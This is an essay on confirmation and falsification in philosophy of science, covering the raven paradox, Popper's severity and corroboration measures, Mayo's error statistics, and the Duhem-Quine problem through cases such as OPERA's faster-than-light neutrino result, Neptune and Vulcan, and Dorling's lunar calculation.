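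Peden (2019), in *A Conciliatory Answer to the Paradox of the Ravens*, doubts that the result seems strange because the degree of support is tiny. People readily accept that a white shoe confirms "all non-black things are non-ravens". If they were overlooking a tiny amount of support, they should overlook it here too, since equivalent statements get the same support. He also points out that tiny amounts add up. In the example above, about a million randomly picked non-black objects that are not ravens support the law as well as one black raven does. Peden thinks this is at least as paradoxical as the original result. It seems less troubling than he suggests, because a million random draws from the world are a million chances to find a white raven.

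### Where the case came from

Another answer looks at how the observer came by the case. In the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence confirms a law if the law and the observer's background knowledge together imply the evidence, and the background knowledge alone does not. If she has picked a raven and then looks at its colour, the law implies that it will be black. If she has picked a shoe, the law implies nothing about its colour. In practice, a case supports the law only if it could have turned out to be a counterexample:

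| The observer picks from | She then checks | Could it have been a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| Ravens | Its colour | Yes |
| Non-black things | Whether it is a raven | Yes, but very rarely |
| Black things | Whether it is a raven | No |
| Shoes | Its colour | No |

A white shoe supports the law that all ravens are black if it came from a heap of assorted non-black things, but not if it came from a shoe cupboard. A black raven from a collection of black things does not test the law, although Nicod's criterion counts it as a confirming instance.

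Testing a law by checking things that lack the predicted property, such as non-black things, is sometimes sensible. To test whether everyone with an infection tests positive, doctors can take people who tested negative and look for the infection by other means. An uninfected person in that group is the counterpart of the white shoe, and it doesn't seem strange to count her as evidence for the law. The method is impractical for ravens only because there are so many non-black things and so few of them could be ravens.

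The weakness of this answer is that it barely addresses cases that someone simply comes across. The law does not imply that an object picked from the whole world will be a black raven, so finding one is irrelevant in the hypothetico-deductive account. Crupi calls this "a bit of a radical move". A Bayesian can handle such cases, provided she knows how likely each kind of object was to turn up.

### When a black raven counts against the law

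I. J. Good, a British statistician, showed in 1967 that a black raven can make the law less probable. Suppose we know that one of two descriptions is true of the birds in some region:

| | Black ravens | White ravens | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is true | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The law is false | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. The probability of this is 100 in 1,000,100 if the law is true and 1,000 in 1,001,001 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 to 10, and a law that started at even odds falls to a probability of about 9%. The bird counts against the law because it is evidence that ravens are common, and in this example ravens are common only if one of them is white.

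How she picked the bird matters here too. If she had picked at random from the ravens alone, the bird would have been certain to be black if the law were true, and would have had a 1,000/1,001 probability of being black if it were false. A black raven would then have supported the law, but only by a factor of 1.001.

Hempel objected that he had meant confirmation without any such background information. Good replied by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who knows logic but nothing about the world. The baby might think it very unlikely that there are any ravens, and so very likely that all ravens are black, since the law has no counterexamples if there are no ravens. Finding a black raven could then lower the law's probability, because it would show that ravens exist, and they may vary in colour. Fitelson finds this argument inconclusive as Good left it, but credits Patrick Maher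 with a rigorous version in 2004. Maher illustrates it with "All unicorns are white", which is almost certainly true because there are almost certainly no unicorns. Discovering a white unicorn would make it much less certain.

Whether a confirming instance counts for or against a law, and how strongly, depends on what the observer already knows. No background information can change the effect of a counterexample in this way, because a single white raven, if correctly reported, makes the law false in Good's region, in the baby's world and everywhere else. This asymmetry goes beyond the fact that a counterexample proves something and a confirming instance does not.

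### Selective confirmation

Goodman suggested a stricter standard in 1954, and in 1972 he and Israel Scheffler defended it against a critic, calling it selective confirmation. An instance must satisfy the law "all ravens are black" and violate the contrary law, "all ravens are not black". A black raven does both. A white shoe satisfies both laws, since they apply only to ravens, so it favours neither. For the same reason, Popper had refused to count places without swans as tests.

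On this view, a confirming instance of a law is a counterexample to the contrary law, an idea that appeals to admirers of Popper. But the first black raven ever seen refuted the contrary law, "no ravens are black", and later ones can only refute it again. The alternatives that matter now are near-laws, such as "all ravens are black except one in a million", and a black raven is consistent with those too. Selective confirmation separates relevant cases from irrelevant ones but doesn't measure how much support any of them provides.

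Selective confirmation also gives up the equivalence condition. The contrary of "all non-black things are non-ravens" is "all non-black things are ravens", which a white shoe violates. The shoe therefore selectively confirms that wording of the law but not the equivalent "all ravens are black". Peden raises a further objection if rivals other than the direct contrary count. White shoes are evidence against "just 1% of non-black things are non-ravens", which is incompatible with "all ravens are black", given that there are non-black things. Scheffler and Goodman can reply that only the direct contrary matters, but they then need a reason for singling it out. Vincent (1975) instead defines selective confirmation so that the evidence has to count against every contrary of the law relative to that evidence.

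Peden's own answer is to distinguish confirming a law from confirming the predictions people associate with it. Saying "all ravens are black" normally suggests that it is safe to expect a raven to be black, but a statement can be very probable without supporting such an expectation. The Elephant's Foot is a lethally radioactive mass under the Chernobyl reactor. It was almost certainly true that everyone who slept on it unprotected in 2019 would live another ten years, because nobody was going to sleep there. Similarly, a white shoe may make the law slightly more probable without making it any safer to predict a raven's colour. This seems to capture what people usually want from a confirming instance. It also explains why the wording matters to them, since "all non-black things are non-ravens" suggests a different prediction.

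### The white shoe in Lu's measures

The problem returns in the measures that Chenguang Lu compares. In *Channels’ Confirmation and Predictions’ Confirmation* he starts from a sample with 20 black ravens, 20 things that are neither black nor ravens, 10 black things that are not ravens and 10 ravens that are not black. He then adds ten cases of one kind or the other:

| Measure | Original sample | Ten more black ravens | Ten more non-black non-ravens |
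|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.238 |
| LR | 2 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| F | 0.333 | 0.385 | 0.455 |
| c* | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

(Lu prints 3 for the last likelihood ratio, but his formula gives 8/3, which is also the figure that agrees with his value of F.)

Ten white shoes support "ravens are black" more than ten black ravens do, as measured by D, LR and F. For LR, this is because the shoes reduce the share of ravens among non-black things from a third to a quarter, while the extra ravens raise their share among black things only from two-thirds to three-quarters. The same holds for LR in the earlier sample of 200 birds, where another dove raises it from 37.5 to 37.85 and another black raven raises it to 37.83.

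For small additions, the shoe has the larger effect on LR whenever c + d is smaller than a(a + b)/b. If black things other than ravens greatly outnumber black ravens, a(a + b)/b is close to a, so the shoe has the larger effect only in a sample with fewer non-black things than black ravens. A fair sample of the world would never have so few non-black things. The condition that non-black things outnumber black ravens is nearly the same as the Bayesians' first assumption, and Lu's example breaks it because a third of his non-black things are ravens.

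Only c*, which compares black ravens with ravens of other colours, is unaffected by the shoes. Lu concludes that c* removes the paradox but violates the equivalence condition. With 10 black ravens, 1 white one and 100 things that are neither black nor ravens, c* is 0.9 for "if it is a raven, it is black" and 0.99 for "if it is not black, it is not a raven".

This is not a problem for rules with exceptions, because such a rule is not equivalent to its contrapositive. In a collection of 99 black ravens, one white raven and no other objects, ravens are mostly black, but the only non-black thing is a raven. The equivalence condition covers only logically equivalent statements, so the paradox does not arise without strict laws. The two grades do conflict for the strict law, but c* was already a poor guide to strict laws, since it gives a refuted law a grade of 0.9.

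### Grue

Even a well-chosen confirming instance also supports laws that nobody wants to accept. In Goodman's example, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue law implies that emeralds first examined after T will be blue. Both laws imply the evidence, so the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and a Bayesian can prefer the green law only by giving it a higher prior. As Crupi says, this is common sense but explains very little. W. V. Quine suggested that only laws about natural kinds gain support from their instances, which would exclude grue things as well as non-ravens. But it is hard to say what makes a kind natural, and changing at a threshold is not enough to disqualify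 one, since water changes abruptly at 0 °C. Hempel conceded that grue rules out any theory that looks only at the logical form of statements. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes*, argues that grue threatens Hempel's theory no more than the raven paradox does.

### Severe tests

Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and that they should count only when they result from a risky prediction. His favourite example was the eclipse expedition of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by an amount nobody would otherwise have expected, and the measurements could easily have contradicted it.

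He measured the severity of a test by the ratio

**P(e | h, b) / P(e | b)**

where h is the hypothesis, e the result and b the background knowledge (not the count b used earlier). If h implies e, the top of the fraction is 1, so the test is more severe the less probable the result was on background knowledge alone. A result with a probability of 1 in 10 gives a severity of 10. A white shoe from the shoe cupboard gives 1, because the hypothesis makes no difference to its colour, so Popper's standard deals with the indoor ornithologist too.

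By Bayes' rule, e also multiplies the probability of h by this ratio, provided that h's initial probability was above zero. Popper and the Bayesians are therefore much closer on which instances are worth having than you would expect from their disagreement over induction.

The ratio implies that well-known facts give a theory no support, since a fact that is part of b has a probability of 1. Critics think this is too harsh. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's theory gave the right figure in 1915, and most physicists regarded this as strong support. Followers of the philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that a known fact can still count if nobody used it to construct the theory. A theory built to fit a fact was never at risk from it, but according to Elie Zahar, Einstein did not need the Mercury data to arrive at his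 theory. This reply preserves Popper's idea of risk, but the ratio expresses it only if we set b to what someone who did not know about this extra shift would have known.

### Repeating a test and varying it

Popper held that repeating a test brings diminishing returns. Once an experiment has given the same result many times, everyone expects that result, and P(e | b) and the severity are both close to 1. If expectations follow Laplace's rule, the first black raven has a severity of 2 and the hundredth a severity of 1.01.

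This explanation is awkward for Popper because it assumes that past results make similar results more probable. In his argument that laws have zero probability, he treated instances as independent. If they are, the hundredth black raven is as surprising as the first, and the test never loses severity. He could reply that at some point scientists add "such tests come out this way" to their background knowledge as a conjecture. But then severity should drop all at once when they adopt it, not gradually.

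A test that differs in kind from earlier ones keeps P(e | b), the probability of the evidence given background knowledge alone, low. Crupi illustrates this with the hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports the hypothesis more than finding it in tigers and lions, because lions are so similar to tigers that their result was predictable. Suppose the gene has a 50% chance of being in tigers and, if tigers have it, a 95% chance of being in lions and a 60% chance of being in elephants. Finding it in tigers and lions then multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by about 2.1, while finding it in tigers and elephants multiplies it by about 3.3.

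In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that a hypothesis's support depends on the variety of tests it has survived, not their number. In his method, investigators list the circumstances that have falsified similar hypotheses, in order of importance. The first test varies the most important circumstance, the second varies the top two in every combination, and so on. Each harder test that a hypothesis passes raises its grade of support. Repeating a test shows that the result was no accident, but it doesn't raise the grade.

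Cohen drew on Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees see colours. Von Frisch trained bees to find food on a blue card among grey ones. He included many shades of grey in case the bees were responding to brightness, moved the cards around in case they remembered the place, and covered them with glass in case they smelled the card. A thousand repetitions with the card in the same place would not have ruled out memory. Similarly, someone who boils water in a kitchen every day for years will keep finding that it boils at about 100 °C, but boiling it once on a high mountain shows that the rule fails there.

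Cohen's view suits subjects in which like conditions reliably give like results, but it suits ravens much less well. If one raven in a thousand is an albino and no circumstance on the list predicts which, varying the circumstances will not help to find one. The number of ravens observed then matters a great deal, even though every test is the same. A random sample of 100 ravens has less than a 10% chance of including an albino, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

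### Severity without priors

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's emphasis on severe tests but redefined severity. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Popper judged severity by how surprising a result is against background knowledge, whereas Mayo judges it by how often a procedure would detect an error in repeated use, which requires no prior probabilities.

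Take the rule that more than 95% of ravens are black. If it is false, at least one raven in twenty is some other colour, and a random sample of 59 ravens has at least a 95% chance of including one of these. So if all 59 are black, the rule has passed a severe test. A random sample of five is not a severe test, because there is a 77% chance that all five will be black even if exactly 95% of ravens are. Popper could accept that the number of confirming instances matters here, because a larger sample is more likely to include a counterexample if the rule is false.

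The strict law gets much less support. If all ravens are black except one in a million, a sample of 1,000 will miss the exceptions 99.9% of the time. So although the sample severely tests "nearly all ravens are black", it hardly tests "all ravens are black" against that alternative. Mayo's standard gives good support to claims that allow some exceptions, but very little to the unrestricted laws that interested Popper most. Larry Laudan similarly complained that her approach risks a "balkanization" of science into separate experimental inferences. Crupi also questions how well it can work for high-level theories, since nobody can list their possible rivals in the orderly way that error rates require.

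### Measures of corroboration

Popper also tried to give a theory's whole record of tests a single score, its degree of corroboration. One of his formulas is

**C = [P(e | h, b) − P(e | b)] / [P(e | h, b) − P(e and h | b) + P(e | b)]**

The formula gives scores from −1 to 1. A counterexample has probability 0 under the hypothesis, so it always scores −1, however surprising it was. Favourable results score differently depending on how improbable they were.

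Popper's formula for corroboration also works for a law with zero probability. Suppose that e is a run of n black ravens, with a probability of 1/(n + 1) by Laplace's rule. The law's corroboration is then n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one raven, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred, although the law's probability stays at 0. So by this formula, a law with many confirming instances can be much better corroborated than one with few. Popper insisted, however, that the number is meaningful only if e reports sincere and ingenious attempts to refute the law, and whether it does cannot be calculated from these probabilities.

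Popper wanted corroboration to reward successful prediction, and also to reward bold, informative hypotheses, which are less probable because they rule out more possibilities. In *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (2018), Jan Sprenger turned these aims into formal conditions and proved that no measure based on how much evidence and hypothesis raise each other's probability can satisfy them together.

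A small example shows the conflict. Suppose two incompatible hypotheses have probabilities of 25% and 5%, and both imply a result whose overall probability is 50%, so they predict it equally well. The result has a probability of 33% if the first hypothesis is false, and 47% if the second is false. It therefore distinguishes the first hypothesis from its negation better than it does the second, and a measure that increases with this difference must give the more probable hypothesis the higher score. Popper's formula gives 0.40 for the first hypothesis and 0.34 for the second, bolder one.

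On his formula, a hypothesis can score at most 1 minus its prior probability, so the bolder hypothesis could eventually reach 0.95 and the safer one only 0.75. But the bolder hypothesis cannot get ahead on evidence that both imply. It must also predict something that the safer one does not, and survive that test.

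## When a counterexample does not refute

Scientists often keep a law after someone reports a counterexample, and sometimes they are right to. The report may be mistaken. The failed prediction may also have depended on another assumption, and that assumption, rather than the law, may be false. If the law is statistical, no single outcome contradicts it.

### The price of one reported exception

The earlier calculations treated every report as correct, so a white raven always reduced the odds on the law to zero. Suppose instead that an observer mistakenly records a black raven as white once in every 1,000 sightings. If the law is true, her only reports of exceptions are these errors. On the rival hypothesis, 5% of ravens are some other colour, and she always reports those as exceptions.

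She then reports an exception with probability 0.001 if the law is true, and with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.05095, if the rival is true. One reported exception therefore divides the odds on the law by about 51. A confirming report has probability 0.999 under the law and 0.95 × 0.999 under the rival, so it multiplies the odds by 1/0.95, or about 1.053. It therefore takes 77 confirming reports to offset one reported exception.

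In general, if the rival puts the share of real exceptions at r and the error rate is ε, one reported exception divides the odds on the law by

**1 − r + r/ε**

With r at 5%, the price of an exception depends on the error rate as follows:

| Error rate | One reported exception divides the odds by | Confirming reports that offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45 | 8 |
| 1% | 5.95 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 77 |
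| 0.01% | 501 | 122 |
| 0.0001% | 50,001 | 211 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds about 45 to the number of confirming reports needed to outweigh a reported counterexample, and that number grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. If the error rate is zero, no number of confirming reports is enough, and a single report of a white raven refutes the law for good.

At any higher error rate, the odds on the law can recover. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the law started at even odds. After reports of 100 black ravens and one white one, the odds are 3.3 to 1 in its favour. They hold steady when about 1.3% of reports are exceptions. If the law is true, only 0.1% of reports will be exceptions, and if the rival is true, about 5% will be, so a long record will favour whichever is correct.

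### The same error many times over

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistaken report does not make another more likely. Two reported exceptions then divide the odds by 51 × 51, or about 2,600. But if the observer has a scratched lens that makes black birds look white, the second report adds almost no further evidence.

OPERA, a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, timed neutrinos arriving from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. On 22 September 2011, the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which would contradict the law that nothing travels faster than light.

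Critics suspected the beam because CERN made the neutrinos from proton pulses 10.5 microseconds long. The team could not tell which proton had produced which neutrino, so it had to compare whole distributions of times. CERN then supplied much shorter bunches. According to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012), twenty neutrinos timed this way again arrived 60 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds.

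Giacomelli (2013), a member of the team, describes what happened next in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*. In December 2011 his colleagues checked the 8.3 km optical cable that carried the time signal into the laboratory and found a bad connection that delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. When they corrected for the delay, the neutrinos appeared to be slower than light. There was also a second error, in the calibration of a clock.

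The team dated the cable fault using cosmic-ray muons, which sometimes crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. The two detectors' clocks had drifted apart in August 2008 and stayed apart until the repair, so the fault affected all the data from 2009 to 2011. This included the data from the short-bunch test, which removed the error that critics suspected but not the one caused by the cable.

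Using a different detector was far more informative than repeating the measurement with OPERA. ICARUS, also at Gran Sasso, timed only seven neutrinos in October and November 2011, and *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that their speeds were compatible with that of light. OPERA's corrected analysis, by Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, used 15,223 neutrinos and found a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, within the margin of error. After the team improved the timing system, a run in May 2012 found a difference of only 0.6 nanoseconds, give or take about 3, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012).

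Suppose that any such apparatus has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden timing fault. The chance that two independent detectors are both faulty is then 1 in 10,000, but running the same detector again, or recording another 15,000 neutrinos with it, leaves the chance at 1 in 100. OPERA's result was reproducible, as Popper required, in the sense that the team could produce it again, but a refutation also requires the effect to appear with a different apparatus.

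Physicists had good reason to doubt the result from the start. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, whereas OPERA's discrepancy was about one part in 40,000. (The supernova neutrinos had much lower energies, so the two results did not strictly conflict.)

### Which assumption failed

The OPERA team used clock readings, a measured distance and an assumed cable delay to infer that neutrinos had outrun light. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that results in physics normally depend on such assumptions. If a theory T and an auxiliary assumption A together imply a result e, and e does not occur, then T and A cannot both be true. Logic alone does not show whether T, A or both are false. A physicist who blames T is relying on her confidence in A.

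In 1951 W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to knowledge as a whole. He held that we can keep any statement despite contrary experience if we make drastic enough changes to other statements we accept. The problem of deciding which statement to blame is now called the Duhem–Quine problem.

Aizawa (2025) raises a more basic objection to Popper's account in *Disconfirmation is not modus tollens*, a short article in *The Reasoner*. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in a Vienna hospital in the 1840s and wanted to know why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity clinic than in another. Many doctors blamed atmospheric influences. Semmelweis asked how these could have affected one clinic for years and spared similarly predisposed women in the other.

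Popper and Hempel would treat Semmelweis's reasoning as modus tollens: if the atmosphere is to blame, the clinics will have equal death rates; they do not; so it is not to blame. Aizawa objects that this reading uses the "if" of formal logic, which requires no connection between the two statements it joins, whereas Semmelweis was thinking about what the atmosphere would physically cause. In Aizawa's view, Semmelweis rejected the hypothesis because it could not explain the difference in death rates, and later supported his own because it could explain why washing hands in a chemical solution reduced the deaths. On this account, scientists can count a successful prediction in a theory's favour without committing a logical fallacy.

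This seems right about what Semmelweis had in mind, but his argument still works as modus tollens. If the atmosphere would cause equal death rates, then the material conditional "if the atmosphere is to blame, the rates are equal" is also true, so the deduction is valid. Semmelweis's wording also includes the auxiliary assumption that Duhem would look for, that the women in the two clinics were similarly predisposed. Someone determined to defend the atmospheric explanation could have denied that assumption.

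### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was clearly straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Each worked out where such a planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. A planet placed at random along the zodiac would be that close about once in 180 times, so an apparent counterexample to Newton's theory had become one of its most impressive confirming instances.

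In 1859 Le Verrier found an extra shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures, which Einstein's general theory of relativity would explain in 1915. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter as the explanation, this time between Mercury and the sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing a planet cross the sun's disc, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses for decades, but it does not exist.

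Costa (2025) uses the two cases in *Evidence and Elimination* to argue that a theory should be rejected when it makes the data far less probable than a rival does. To compare a theory that has adjustable quantities with one that has none, he averages the probability of the data over all the values those quantities could take. This penalises a theory rescued by an assumption that could have fitted many other results. Suppose unseen matter could equally well have produced any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds a century. The observed figure, to the nearest arcsecond, would then have had a probability of about 1 in 100. General relativity has nothing to adjust here and predicts 43, so the measurement would favour it by nearly 100 to 1, before counting the failed searches for Vulcan.

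Neptune's mass and orbit were just as adjustable. But there was no serious rival explanation for Uranus's motion, and the values that fitted that motion also gave Galle a position to search.

Costa concludes that a theory is never refuted in isolation, and he attributes this view to Popper's later writings. It fits the behaviour of astronomers, who kept using Newton's theory for the 56 years between Le Verrier's discovery and Einstein's. Yet if the measurements were right, the combination of Newton's theory and the accepted list of bodies in the solar system was already false in 1859, whether or not anyone had thought of an alternative. Astronomers needed Einstein's theory to tell which part to give up.

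### Dividing the blame

In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) restates his 1979 calculation of how much a failed prediction should reduce confidence in a theory and how much it should reduce confidence in an auxiliary assumption. His example is the moon, which appears to be speeding up very gradually in its orbit. Laplace believed he had derived the observed rate from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated this as a triumph. Decades later Adams, who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected prediction no longer matched the observed rate, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

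Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory and A the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation are too weak to matter. Dorling gives T a prior probability of 0.9 and A one of 0.6, and takes them to be independent:

| | Prior probability | Probability of the observed rate | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.897 |
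| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

The figure of 0.05 is the chance that some unknown disturbance would happen to produce an effect of the right direction and size. The 0.001 is lower because, by his estimate, only 2% of the credible rivals to Newton's theory would predict that the moon speeds up to anything like this extent without a disturbance, and their predictions would still have to match the observed size. The theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption's falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

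He also calculated how the probabilities would have changed if Laplace had been right. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on a website devoted to Popper's philosophy, T would have risen to 0.996 and A to 0.964. The success would have multiplied the odds on T by about 30, whereas the failure divided them by only 1.03. One such success would make up for about 115 such failures, provided that each failure involved a new auxiliary assumption as doubtful as this one. The observer of ravens needed 77 confirming instances to offset one counterexample. Both figures follow from Bayes' rule, and they differ because of what the alternatives to the law predict.

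Dorling came to see the 2% figure, which reflects how improbable the observed rate was on rival theories, as the decisive factor in T's survival. T survives even if it starts out less probable than A. If we swap the priors, so that T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 and A still drops to 0.067. But if every rival to Newton's theory had made the observed rate as probable as an unknown disturbance would, T would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling thinks this is why failed predictions do more damage in the social sciences, where some plausible rival has usually predicted the actual result. When workers' living standards rose under capitalism instead of falling as Marx had predicted, nearly every other theory could accommodate the rise.

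A failed prediction can raise a theory's probability. Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and by Dorling's account the measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the theory, because other views of magnetism gave little reason to expect any such effect.

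In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a more general treatment. He wanted to isolate the damage that T suffers simply because T and A cannot both be true. If the observation has no other bearing on T, the new probability of T is

**P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(T) × P(A | T)]**

Strevens's formula requires no estimate of how well T's rivals explain the anomaly. It always lowers T's probability, but by less when A was already doubtful. For the moon it gives 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, the same figure as assuming that the rivals predicted the observed rate just as well. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the simplifying assumption is far stronger than it looks. The lunar case supports them, because the observed rate was fifty times less probable on one of the three surviving combinations than on the other two, and the formula leaves out that difference. *The Quine-Duhem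 Thesis* compares the two models and also favors Dorling's.

### Whether the calculation solves the problem

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter of her book on error, Deborah Mayo (1996) denies that a calculation like Dorling's can solve Duhem's problem. She calls the lunar case "Dorling's homework problem", in which the task is to find probabilities that yield the verdict scientists reached. Someone who swapped the roles of T and A throughout would reach the opposite verdict with equally good arithmetic. In her view, the Bayesian has only replaced Duhem's question of which assumption is false with the question of which probabilities are correct.

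Mayo also thinks that 0.003 is much too low for A. A prior of 0.6 suggests that nobody had tested A severely, which is a good reason not to blame T. Tidal friction might explain the anomaly, but someone has to test for it to show that it does. Until then, scientists can leave the question of blame open, which Mayo counts as an advantage of her approach.

Her last point is sound as advice about what to do next, but her complaint about arbitrary inputs is less convincing here. She cites Abner Shimony's recommendation to reserve a good deal of probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet, whereas Dorling reserves at most 0.1. But even if we lower the prior of T to 0.5, the anomaly only reduces it to 0.493. The verdict depends mainly on the 2%, and astronomers could argue about that with evidence. Laplace, for instance, had shown that if gravity travelled at a finite speed, the moon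 would speed up far too much unless gravity was enormously faster than light. Astronomers could not argue this way about theories still unknown, because nobody can say what those theories would predict.

The calculation also covers only the assumptions that someone has listed. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was measured at 35.83 instead of 36. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach calculated that this result should lower the probability of Prout's hypothesis only from 0.9 to 0.878, and the probability that the measurements were accurate enough from 0.6 to 0.073. *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent never gave the hypothesis a probability anywhere near 0.9. Better measurements did not bring chlorine's weight to 36. In the twentieth century chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two kinds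 of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, so much of the blame belonged to the assumption that all atoms of an element weigh the same, which few chemists in 1815 would have thought to question.

### Rescues that add predictions

Popper knew that a determined defender can always save a theory, so in section 20 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he adopted the methodological rule that a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable. "All ravens are black except the one in this tree" breaks this rule because it forbids less than the original law and predicts nothing new. Popper's best-known complaint of this kind, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Marxism began as a genuinely predictive theory and its followers then adjusted it to fit the facts.

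The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the hypothesis that objects shrink slightly in their direction of motion, which physicists had introduced to explain why they could not detect the earth's motion through the ether. In 1959 he conceded to Adolf Grünbaum that this hypothesis was testable, although less so than Einstein's theory.

A Popperian can also ask how well each assumption has done in separate tests. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that auxiliary assumptions, like theories, have degrees of corroboration, and that scientists can use these to decide what to blame, which would put falsificationists on an equal footing with Bayesians. This is a sensible reply to the charge that Duhem's point destroys falsificationism. Still, the lunar case shows that the better-supported assumption is not always the one to keep, because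 the choice also depends heavily on how well the alternatives to each assumption account for the anomaly.

The rule also does not distinguish the Neptune hypothesis from the Vulcan hypothesis. Both predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, which made Newton's theory more testable, so Popper would have had to welcome both. Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, added the condition that some of the new predictions must succeed. He thought we should judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core*, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When scientists meet an anomaly, they agree to keep the hard core and revise the *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if they only account for facts after others have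 discovered them. By this standard the Neptune hypothesis was progress, but the Vulcan hypothesis was not, because its new prediction failed.

Lakatos's view nearly reverses Popper's asymmetry. In his view, every programme faces anomalies all the time, so counterexamples do little to distinguish a good one from a bad one, and a programme survives through a few successful surprising predictions. Dorling meant his figures for the moon as an attack on the casual attitude to refutations that he found in Lakatos and others, though they seem to support Lakatos's view. *The Duhem Problem* quotes him as saying that this attitude is justified only under stringent conditions, namely that the theory is already much more likely true than false and that no plausible rival readily explains the anomaly.

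Lakatos also set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover. A supporter of Vulcan in 1880 could reasonably have said that the planet was small and hard to see. As Mayo notes, Lakatos conceded that scientists with enough ingenuity could defend any hard core progressively. His standard therefore works better for judging a programme's past than for deciding whether to abandon it today.

### Laws that rule out no outcome

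A statistical law can survive a counterexample even when the report of it is correct and every auxiliary assumption is true. All the ravens in a random sample of 100 could be white without contradicting the law that at least 95% of ravens are black. Popper therefore proposed treating very improbable results as if the law had ruled them out.

Popper could not have meant that scientists should reject a law whenever something improbable happens. If a coin is fair, every particular sequence of 1,000 tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so any sequence that comes up is extremely improbable. Counting heads does not by itself solve the problem, because even the most likely number, 500, comes up only 2.5% of the time. In sections 65 to 68 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he therefore considers deviations that physicists can reproduce. Someone who could, at will, produce long runs with far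 too many heads would be right to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because Popper's rule forbids explaining a regular effect as a series of coincidences.

Significance tests, which R. A. Fisher made popular in the 1920s, work in much the same way. Before the experiment, the statistician chooses a range of results that are far from the expected result and that together have a low probability, often 5%, if the hypothesis is true. She rejects the hypothesis if the result falls in that range. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the range could be fewer than 469 heads or more than 531, which has a probability of 4.6%. Fisher, like Popper, held that an experiment can count against such a hypothesis but never establish it. Donald Gillies, who proposed an explicit "falsifying rule" for statistical laws in 1971, also required each result in the range to be improbable compared with the most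 likely one, so the range cannot include 500 heads.

If exactly 95% of all ravens were black, the sample of 100 would have a 6.3% chance of containing nine or more white ones and a 2.8% chance of containing ten or more. At the 5% level, then, ten white ravens refute the rule but nine do not. A stricter level, such as 1%, would require twelve, and logic does not determine which level is right.

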